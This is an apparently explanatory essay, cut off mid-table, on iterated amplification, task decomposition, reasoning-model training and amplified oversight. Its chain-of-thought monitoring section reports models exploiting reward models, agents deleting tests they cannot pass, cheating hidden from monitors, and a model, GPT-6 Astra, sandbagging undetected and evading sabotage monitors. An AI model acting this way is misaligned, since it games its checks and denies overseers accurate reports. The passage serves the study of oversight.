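Language models get worse at using a text as it gets longer, even when it fits in their context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the text out of the lead model's context and store it as a variable in a Python environment. The lead model starts with a short description of the text, such as its length. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, and asks another model a question about each piece. A short loop can make thousands of these calls without the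 lead model having to read or copy out the pieces. The pointers in Ought's workspaces had the same purpose.

The researchers used GPT-5 as the lead model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. They also tested a version that could run code but couldn't make sub-calls. Each cell shows the score out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | Code and sub-calls |
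|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24 ($0.13) | 58 ($0.18) | 62 ($0.11) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (too long) | 88 ($0.44) | 91 ($0.99) |
| Labelling and counting entries (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44 ($0.14) | 36 ($0.37) | 56 ($0.43) |
| Comparing entries in pairs (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 44 ($0.69) | 58 ($0.33) |

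In the first two rows, nearly all the improvement came from letting one model search the text with code. Dividing the work among copies of the model added only three or four points. On the research questions, OpenCode, a coding agent that kept the documents in a file, scored 94, slightly more than the recursive system.

Sub-calls raised scores on the other two tasks. Counting how many entries ask about a person, for example, requires judging what each entry means, which code that looks for keywords does badly. On OOLONG, sub-calls added 12 points to GPT-5's score at about three times the cost. On the pair-comparison task, letting sub-calls make further sub-calls raised the score from 58 to 76 at three levels. This is good evidence that dividing a task can extend what a strong model does, at least when the task consists of many similar small judgements.

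A weaker lead model gained less. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66 on the software questions without sub-calls and 56 with them. On OOLONG, its score fell from 48 with one level of sub-calls to 26 with two. It often made syntax errors in its code, and each added level gave it more chances to make them.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other open models and found larger losses. On OOLONG questions with up to about 65,000 tokens of text, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read everything, 60 with one level of sub-calls and 55 with two. When the task was to find a single phrase, both models always found it without sub-calls, but DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85 percent with one level and 70 percent with two. Its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 344. In one case the text contained a made-up "magic number", but the recursive system answered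 from general knowledge instead and returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Wang ran only 20 questions, once in each condition, and some of the failures were answers in the wrong format. The formatting problem also undermines his most favourable result for recursion, DeepSeek's rise from zero to 42 percent on OOLONG. Without sub-calls, the model had found the answers but scored zero because it wrote them as long explanations. The slowness is partly due to Zhang and colleagues' software, which makes its calls one after another.

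The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues found that recursion consistently helped GPT-5 once a text passed about 16,000 tokens, while Kimi K2 could evidently handle much longer texts without recursion. The length at which dividing a text becomes worthwhile therefore depends on the model, and it will change as models get better at handling long texts.

### Who found the division?

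The lead model in a recursive system writes its own code for every question, so it decides how to divide the task, which GPT-3 did not do in the arithmetic test. But the researchers' instructions recommend splitting the text and querying each piece, and they include examples. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples greatly improved performance, even when they were unrelated to the task. Qwen3-Coder also needed a warning about cost, because it made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks without one.

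They also measured how much it helps to know in advance how to divide a problem. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems, each made of smaller problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 tried the problems on its own, then as a recursive system without hints about how to divide them, and then as one with hints.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, own division | Recursive, with hints |
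|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it divided the problems itself than when it didn't divide them, and it did best with the researchers' hints. In logic and chess it did well without hints, but the recursive system could also run code, so dividing the problems may explain only part of those gains. This difference between subjects isn't visible in the average. Problems in all five subjects could be divided well, but in mathematics and computer science the model usually failed to find a good division on its own.

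Training may help with this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder running as a recursive system. Its scores on the four long-text tasks rose by a median of 28 percent, although the examples came from different tasks. They trained it only to direct the sub-calls, because they thought that answering a sub-call takes little more than ordinary ability. In the 2018 design, the model H′ learned the same job from a person.

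### A million steps with voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where every step has to be right. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Earlier experiments had found that models working alone succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and fail almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

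They made a separate call for every move, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained for extended reasoning. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. They repeated the call for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that a call is right with probability *p* and that there is only one wrong answer to choose from. If the right answer wins, it has received exactly *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote turns this into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and makes the sequence less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

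1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. Without voting, the chance of making every move correctly would be practically zero. With a lead of two it would be about 35 percent, and with a lead of three about 99.9 percent.

The researchers required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly, using more than three million calls. In theory, the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the necessary lead increases very slowly. Voting stays practical because each call makes only one move. If each call had to make several, the number of calls needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, since two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence.

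The formula assumes that votes are independent, but calls to the same model sometimes make the same mistake. One move needed 18 votes because many calls misread which disk was on top of a stack. Meyerson and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with signs of confusion, so they discarded any response that was very long or in the wrong format. This reduced the number of moves on which two calls were both wrong. Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers this to about 23 percent.

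Meyerson and colleagues divided the task themselves and wrote the strategy into every prompt. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. Anyone who knows this rule can write a short program that solves the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they were testing whether models can carry out a known plan reliably. The result is impressive as a test of that, but it doesn't show whether a model could find such a plan, or whether less tidy work can be divided into steps this small.

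In a preliminary experiment, copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other copies voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards factored cognition without a researcher's plan, though the model's training data presumably included well-known methods for breaking up multiplication.

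### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that takes many actions, such as searching the web or running commands, and responds to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the members had no contact with each other. In the second, a leader assigned and checked their work. In the third, they discussed the work as equals, and the fourth had both a leader and discussion among members. The researchers tested nine models on six sets of tasks, and gave the teams and the single agents the same total budget.

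| Task | Best team, compared with a single agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for instance, a leader raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. Several agents could search different sources at once, while a single agent went through them one by one and covered too few.

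The Minecraft tasks show how a task can be divided badly. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team with a leader, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third, the only one needed, made the wall. The lead model had divided a task that had no parts worth separating, and the team used up its budget on messages.

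Kim and colleagues put the overhead of coordination at 58 percent for a team whose members had no contact, 285 percent for one with a leader, and 515 percent for one with both a leader and discussion. The budget was fixed, so coordination left less of it for the task. Developers who can afford a larger budget can avoid that limit. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that agents use 15 times as many tokens, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that companies report large gains from teams at many times the cost of a single agent. It adds that the outcome of these comparisons depends on what the researchers hold constant. A team that does worse on an equal budget can still be the best choice for someone who cares only about the answer.

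The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This makes sense, because a strong agent leaves little room for improvement and coordination still takes extra work. But the threshold is a rough guide. Teams helped a great deal in financial analysis and only slightly in web research, although single agents had similar success rates in the two, 35 and 32 percent. The statistical model behind the threshold explains 37 percent of the variation in results. Whether a task has parts that agents can work on independently seems to matter at least as much as the single agent's success rate.

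A single agent may be able to provide some of the benefit of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes an agent with a library of written skills, each containing the instructions that a specialised team member would have had. The agent came close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. It began to fail when the library grew too large, especially if the skills were easy to confuse, and sorting them into a hierarchy helped. Good instructions seem valuable, as Shah expected, but one model that sees the whole task can often use them as well as a team can.

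## Are reasoning models a form of iterated amplification?

Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. As in iterated amplification, a model does better when it spends more computation on a question, its developers train it on the results, and the improved model starts the next round. But in the best-documented method, software checks the final answers and nobody divides the questions into smaller ones. That method is much closer to expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used, than to what Christiano proposed for tasks with no checkable answer.

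### The case for yes

Amplification works only if a slow version of a model does better than a quick one, and long reasoning can make it do much better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that solved 61.8 percent of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. These are different models, so length explains only part of the gap.

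Using more copies of GPT-4o didn't close the gap with DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent with one answer. Guo and colleagues point out that separate attempts can't build on each other. In a long chain of thought, a model can find a mistake, go back and try another method.

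Developers can also train a model to skip the slow thinking. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) describes a method called context distillation, in which a model receives detailed instructions, works through a problem on a scratch pad, and is then trained to give the same final answer directly. A model can learn to add eight-digit numbers this way without writing out the steps. The method is nearly the same as Christiano's distillation step, except that the slow system is one model with a scratch pad instead of a person with several assistants.

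Some participants in online discussions of iterated amplification have argued that reasoning models resemble it. One said that much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from having models take a long time to work something out and then training them to work it out faster. Another suggested thinking of a language model as a simulated person. On this view, training on the conclusions the model reaches by reasoning is similar to training on the conclusions of people who have thought about a problem, which is the basic idea of iterated amplification.

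### DeepSeek-R1 step by step

DeepSeek began with a base model that had learned only to continue text, mostly from web pages and e-books. It trained this model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. (There was also a small set of rules about format.) The training then compared each reward *r*ᵢ with the others in its group:

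*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their results all equal the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

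The 16 attempts and the checking program play the role of the amplified team. They produce a better answer than a single attempt usually would, and training moves the model towards it. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning also became longer, and it began to check its work and reconsider its approach, although this training included no examples of either. The base model had probably seen such reasoning before, since its training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

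DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added several more stages, which produced three intermediate versions before DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | How DeepSeek trained it | Counterpart in iterated amplification | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model, with rewards for right answers | Amplification and distillation in one step | 77.9% |
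| Dev1 | The base model imitated thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be readable | Distillation | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | Amplification and distillation in one step | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning examples selected from Dev2's attempts | Amplification by selection, then distillation | 78.1% |
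| R1 | More reinforcement learning, partly on general questions scored by other models | Another round, partly aimed at people's preferences | 79.8% |

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than the model it imitated, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The next round of reinforcement learning recovered 15 of those points. This is a practical example of Nguyen's condition that a round is worth running only if amplification improves performance by more than distillation reduces it.

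The full sequence added only two points to the AIME score, and the final model scored 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, below R1-Zero's 75.8. The later stages helped much more with programming and following instructions. These results are therefore weak evidence that repeated rounds steadily improve a model's reasoning, though that was only one purpose of the later stages.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the 800,000 examples. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME after this training, compared with 47 percent for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error. Copying a stronger model's reasoning seems to be an efficient way for a smaller model to gain ability.

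But these smaller models learned to write out the long reasoning, whereas Christiano's distillation step is meant to make it unnecessary. DeepSeek's models improved mostly by getting better at long reasoning, so their training resembles iterated amplification less in the distillation step than in the amplification step.

### The case for no

Iterated amplification takes its goal from the person who divides the questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues called the lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and expert iteration.

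DeepSeek had an external objective for all of its main reasoning tasks. Its 26,000 mathematics questions had answers that a program could match, and it left out proofs because they are hard to check. For writing and other open-ended tasks, it used reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people or other models will prefer. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit the reward model. Christiano proposed iterated amplification for tasks without a reliable reward, and Guo and colleagues call large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

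No one coordinates the reasoning either. DeepSeek deliberately avoided teaching R1-Zero how to reason because its researchers suspected that human methods would limit what the model could discover. They also tried a method inspired by AlphaGo, in which the model divided its answers into parts and a tree search explored different ways to continue. The search could improve answers when it used a judge model trained beforehand, but they couldn't get the model to improve repeatedly through its own search, because there were too many possible continuations and it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished solutions.

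The reasoning also takes place in one long context, so it is much more like one person with more time than a tree of people who each see one piece of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. This fits the argument that understanding grows when the same mind keeps asking and answering questions, and offers little support for the factored cognition hypothesis.

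When DeepSeek collected correct solutions and trained a model to imitate them, it was essentially using expert iteration. Many attempts and a checker form the slow expert, and the model is the apprentice. A method called STaR had already trained language models on their own successful reasoning in 2022. The reinforcement learning stages differ because the model also learns from its failures, but they rely on the same external score. Reasoning models are good evidence that the general cycle works for language models, but they provide little evidence about whether a person's way of dividing questions could replace the score.

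One person in the online discussions asked whether AI companies rely on checkable answers because language models don't reason well enough for iterated amplification to take them very far. Another participant thought this was partly true but also saw a limit in HCH itself, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and getting more evidence from the world often takes much less effort than thinking harder. For example, an HCH tree of any size couldn't predict the weather far ahead from imprecise measurements. If this is right, checkable answers not only make training convenient but also supply information that a closed group of thinkers might never reach on its own.

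### Does training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this kind of training gives a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks, or only makes the model more likely to produce answers the base model could already find with enough attempts. One commenter concluded that in the second case there is no real amplification, so the cycle couldn't take a model much further.

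Another commenter gave a good reason to doubt this conclusion. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training raises its success rate to 95 percent per step, it will complete the task about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). The base model could already do the task in principle, but too rarely to be useful. The trained model could also be a starting point for tasks that were previously out of reach.

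The objection still matters for the early rounds. Under DeepSeek's method, a question contributes nothing if every attempt fails, so the model needs questions that it can sometimes answer. Iterated amplification has a similar requirement, but a person could in theory make an impossible question answerable by dividing it into smaller ones. In the earlier experiment on string puzzles, self-training never took a model beyond what its original version could do with enough attempts, which shows that the limit can be real.

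Even when the gains continue, each one may take more training than the last. Microsoft AI (2026) reported a long run of log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained without distilling other companies' models. Log-linear means that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of computation adds five points, adding another five takes 4,000 units in total.

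### Rewarding steps or answers

Ought had argued that developers should train systems on the steps they take, especially where results arrive too late to be useful. Mathematics allows a direct comparison because researchers can check both the steps and the answer. In 2022, DeepMind researchers including Jonathan Uesato compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. Both produced similar rates of correct answers, but with feedback on steps, fewer of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that on harder competition problems, a reward model trained on people's judgements of each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final results.

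Snell's thesis includes a similar comparison with Google's PaLM 2. When a reward model chose among many generated solutions, the process reward model did much better than the outcome reward model. But the process reward model worked best when the researchers ranked each solution only by the score for its last step. Taking the lowest step score or multiplying the step scores together, which are both close to Ought's requirement that every step pass, worked less well. The last score may work better because it is based on the entire solution rather than an isolated step.

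The process reward model was also easier to exploit when it had more control. One method used its scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. This worked better than choosing among complete solutions when compute was limited, but worse when there was a lot of it. On easy problems, more searching led to solutions that exploited the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek found the same weakness when it tried process rewards in training. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether it is right is harder. Models didn't label steps reliably enough, and paying people to do it would have been too expensive. When a model supplied the rewards, the model being trained learned to exploit them. Guo and colleagues concluded that process reward models were useful for choosing between answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They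 said their failures don't show that the approach can't work.

These results are compatible with the earlier mathematics studies, because training a model for thousands of steps gives it many more chances to exploit a flawed judge than choosing the best of 64 finished solutions does.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend rewards for final answers. Such rewards could improve the reasoning too. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and reach it 30 percent of the time. DeepSeek's formula gives sound attempts an average score of about +0.6 and unsound ones about −0.6, so the training favours sound reasoning even though no one reads it.

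However, an unsound attempt that happens to be right still gets +0.8, the same as a sound one. Lucky guesses are fairly common on multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek used 22,000 of these, with four to eight options each. More importantly, the argument holds only if sound reasoning is the most reliable way to earn the reward. This is usually true in mathematics, but if the reward depends on whether a person finds an answer convincing, a misleading answer may earn more than an honest one. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't remove the need for the kind of supervision Ought wanted.

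### Deep Cogito's claim

At least one company says that it trains language models by iterated amplification. In April 2025, the San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito released five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It said in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it had trained them through "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)", starting from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen base models.

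Deep Cogito described a loop in which it uses extra computation to get better answers from a model, then trains the model to internalise the improvement. A footnote compares the techniques for the first step to chain of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. The company also kept its models' reasoning fairly short, partly because short chains are easier to distil. Keeping the reasoning short is closer to Christiano's idea than anything in DeepSeek's recipe, since the aim is for a quick answer to become as good as a slow one.

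The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the method. Deep Cogito didn't say how many rounds it ran, what questions it used or how much the models improved in each round. It said the method wasn't limited to subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but didn't explain how it identified better answers in other subjects. This omission matters most, because a method that could reliably identify better answers in those subjects would solve the problem that stopped DeepSeek. The announcement also doesn't describe a person dividing questions.

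Deep Cogito reported that its models usually outscored others of similar size on standard tests. For example, its 70-billion-parameter model did better than Llama 3.3 70B. The company ran these tests itself. It first removed the test questions from its training data by searching for matching text, which can miss reworded copies. It also acknowledged that most of its lead in using software tools came from Llama not being properly trained to use them.

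Even if every score is accurate, such comparisons can't show that iteration caused the improvement, because better data or a single round of distillation could have had the same effect. A more useful experiment would train one base model for several rounds, test it after each, and compare it with a copy that received the same amount of training in one round. Deep Cogito also called its method an alignment strategy, but its published results measure the models' ability, not whether they remained trustworthy.

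Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025) introduced three larger models and a new version of the 70-billion-parameter one, and gave a little more detail. For the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the company used a training signal for the reasoning as well as the final answer, to discourage reasoning that wandered. It reported that this model matched the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning chains 60 percent shorter, and that all eight of its models had cost less than $3.5 million in total. Shorter chains with equal accuracy would be some evidence of successful distillation, though again the figures are the company's own.

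There is very little independent evidence. Clay (2025), in *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)*, tried the first version on a task that required answering from retrieved documents. He was impressed that it combined several sources without inventing facts, but noted that Deep Cogito had explained its training method only briefly. LLM Reference's *Deep Cogito* lists a version from November 2025 as the company's latest and doesn't have enough sourced test results to grade it for coding. Nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced the training or tested whether the repeated rounds matter. The claim therefore plausibly describes a training loop, but it is unverified as evidence that iterated amplification works.

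### Can people read the reasoning?

Proponents of iterated amplification hoped that dividing a task into small steps would make the work easy to inspect, because people would have endorsed each step. Reasoning models also leave a written record of their steps, but nobody has to endorse it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its written reasoning, which shows that training a model to get right answers doesn't necessarily keep the record readable.

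DeepSeek dealt with this partly by giving the model a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance. Ought had expected a similar conflict between making the steps understandable and getting the best results.

Readable reasoning can also be misleading. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using their versions as a guide. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues warned that this could lead users to trust the model too much, since the style largely reflects DeepSeek's choices.

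Developers now use these written records for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a system's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If an agent writes that it will delete a test it can't pass, a monitor can catch this even when the final report looks fine. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

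OpenAI's practice has been to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models in training. If a grader punished a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing about it. The second outcome would be worse than not punishing the model, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought would no longer detect the cheating. DeepSeek took this precaution only in part. Its reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its reward model for safety scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

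This conflicts with process supervision as Ought imagined it. Ought wanted developers to train each step to make sense to people, but a developer who relies on monitoring has a reason not to train the steps, so that they continue to show what the model is doing. Such a developer would see Deep Cogito's training signal for the reasoning itself as a risk, even if it only rewards efficiency.

Monitoring is also more likely to work if models can't easily control what they write while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters in their reasoning. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models mostly failed, which seemed like good news for monitoring.

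Six months later, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

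Astra showed this behaviour mostly in tests that told it to avoid detection. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the danger may be mainly in tasks that need little written reasoning. When a model has to work out a complicated plan in writing, a monitor can still read that reasoning. But the decrease in monitorability wasn't limited to one unusual test. Monitorability was significantly lower for most lengths of output, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

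If OpenAI hid the reasoning from its graders throughout Astra's training, doing so wasn't enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. This may be because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes the answers more guarded could affect the reasoning too.

Astra's design may also matter, because Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety researchers were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

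Such a design could still amplify a model's ability, since extra passes through the network are a form of extra thinking. But it would lose the property that made amplification attractive for safety, because a person would have no subquestions or answers to inspect. OpenAI said the Astra results show that it is important to develop ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Christiano's original proposal included one such method, giving the overseer access to the new model's internal workings.

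## Does dividing tasks help people oversee AI systems?

In iterated amplification, people and AI systems do a task together by dividing it. Many newer oversight methods leave the task to one AI system and divide the job of judging the result. A model might write a whole program, while other models help a person check separately whether it works, whether it is secure and whether it does anything its users didn't ask for.

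AI companies already use some of these methods, but there is little evidence that dividing tasks helps people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. In a large 2026 experiment, people whose questions had been divided by a model answered slightly more of them correctly but corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

### Four ways to divide a judgement

Recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind researchers led by Jan Leike proposed in 2018, is the closest relative of iterated amplification. Ordinary reward models learn from people's ratings of a system's results. When a result is too complicated for people to rate, the recursive version gives them AI helpers already trained the same way on easier tasks. To judge the design of a computer chip, a person might ask one helper how much heat it will produce and another whether it has security flaws, then use their answers to judge the whole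 design. OpenAI's book-summary project had a similar structure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, still described the tests of recursive reward modelling and debate as limited.

AI critics divide the work only once. One model looks for flaws in another's output, and a person decides which criticisms are sound. OpenAI tried this on computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. It improved people's performance, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. In December 2025 OpenAI described training and deploying a model that reviews code. However, people can often confirm a bug by running a test, which isn't possible for most of the judgements that worry safety researchers.

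With AI feedback, a model replaces the person who compares answers. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people divide the standard for a good answer into a list of principles, and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is better. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. DeepSeek also trained its reasoning model partly on other models' judgements. People can read and debate the principles, but they see few of the individual verdicts, so a model could misapply a principle thousands of times before anyone noticed.

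A rubric splits one judgement into items that a grader marks separately. If item *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and receives a mark *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the total score is

(*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research. Its rubrics contain 8,316 items arranged in trees. OpenAI wrote them with help from the original papers' authors, and a language model grades the agents' work against them. Companies also use rubrics in training. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes having the model judge its own answers to open-ended requests against rubrics.

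Ought rejected an argument if any step failed, so sound arguments rarely passed. A rubric avoids this problem by averaging the marks, so one mistaken mark has little effect. But an answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted items scores 90 percent even if the tenth was the one that mattered. The score also leaves out anything the rubric's writers didn't think of, and a model trained on it will learn to satisfy the listed items.

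### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls methods of this kind amplified oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set the very high goal of oversight as good as it would be if a person understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could think about the decision for as long as they liked. This resembles the considered judgement that Christiano hoped HCH would capture. The paper's lead author, Rohin Shah, had predicted that the relay players would struggle.

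In DeepMind's account, people can't reach this goal alone, so AI systems help them find the reasons. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, much as in debate. More generally, when a question is too hard to judge, overseers reduce it to questions that "we hypothesize can be supervised". This is the factored cognition hypothesis applied to oversight, and DeepMind presents it as not yet established. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest that developers could model and correct for these biases. Ought's judges, who tended to believe whatever they read, showed a bias of this kind.

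The plan relies on several assumptions about how AI will develop:

| Assumption | What follows for oversight |
|---|---|
| AI abilities won't stop at the human level | People will need AI systems to help them supervise |
| Very capable systems could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Methods should fit into today's training process, so that developers can apply them quickly |
| AI could speed up AI research | AI systems may have to do some of the safety work |
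| Abilities won't jump suddenly when computation and research effort grow gradually | Developers can test their methods at each stage, and needn't plan for arbitrarily capable systems yet |

Because of the last assumption, DeepMind's plan demands much less from an oversight method than iterated amplification did. Christiano's argument for trustworthiness has to hold in every round, however capable the model becomes. DeepMind needs a method to work only for the next few generations of models, and expects to find its flaws by testing it. That standard is more realistic, but it works only if researchers can tell when the oversight has failed. They can do this for questions whose answers they know, but they have to hope the results carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

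Rishub Jain, who contributed to DeepMind's plan, led two studies in 2026 that tested oversight in this way. Both looked for complementarity, where people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. This is possible if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe.

### When the real question disappears

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. They compared people with AI on 952 test questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent correctly, while groups of crowd workers, deciding by majority, answered 49.9 percent correctly.

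The researchers then tried a method they called subtask delegation on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer every subtask where its confidence was below 0.8, and could change the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. On average it made about nine subtasks per question and sent fewer than two of them to people.

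The results on 122 test questions varied enormously by subject.

| Type of question | People alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several searches to find (FACTS Search) | 45% | 55% |
| Comprehension of long stories (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
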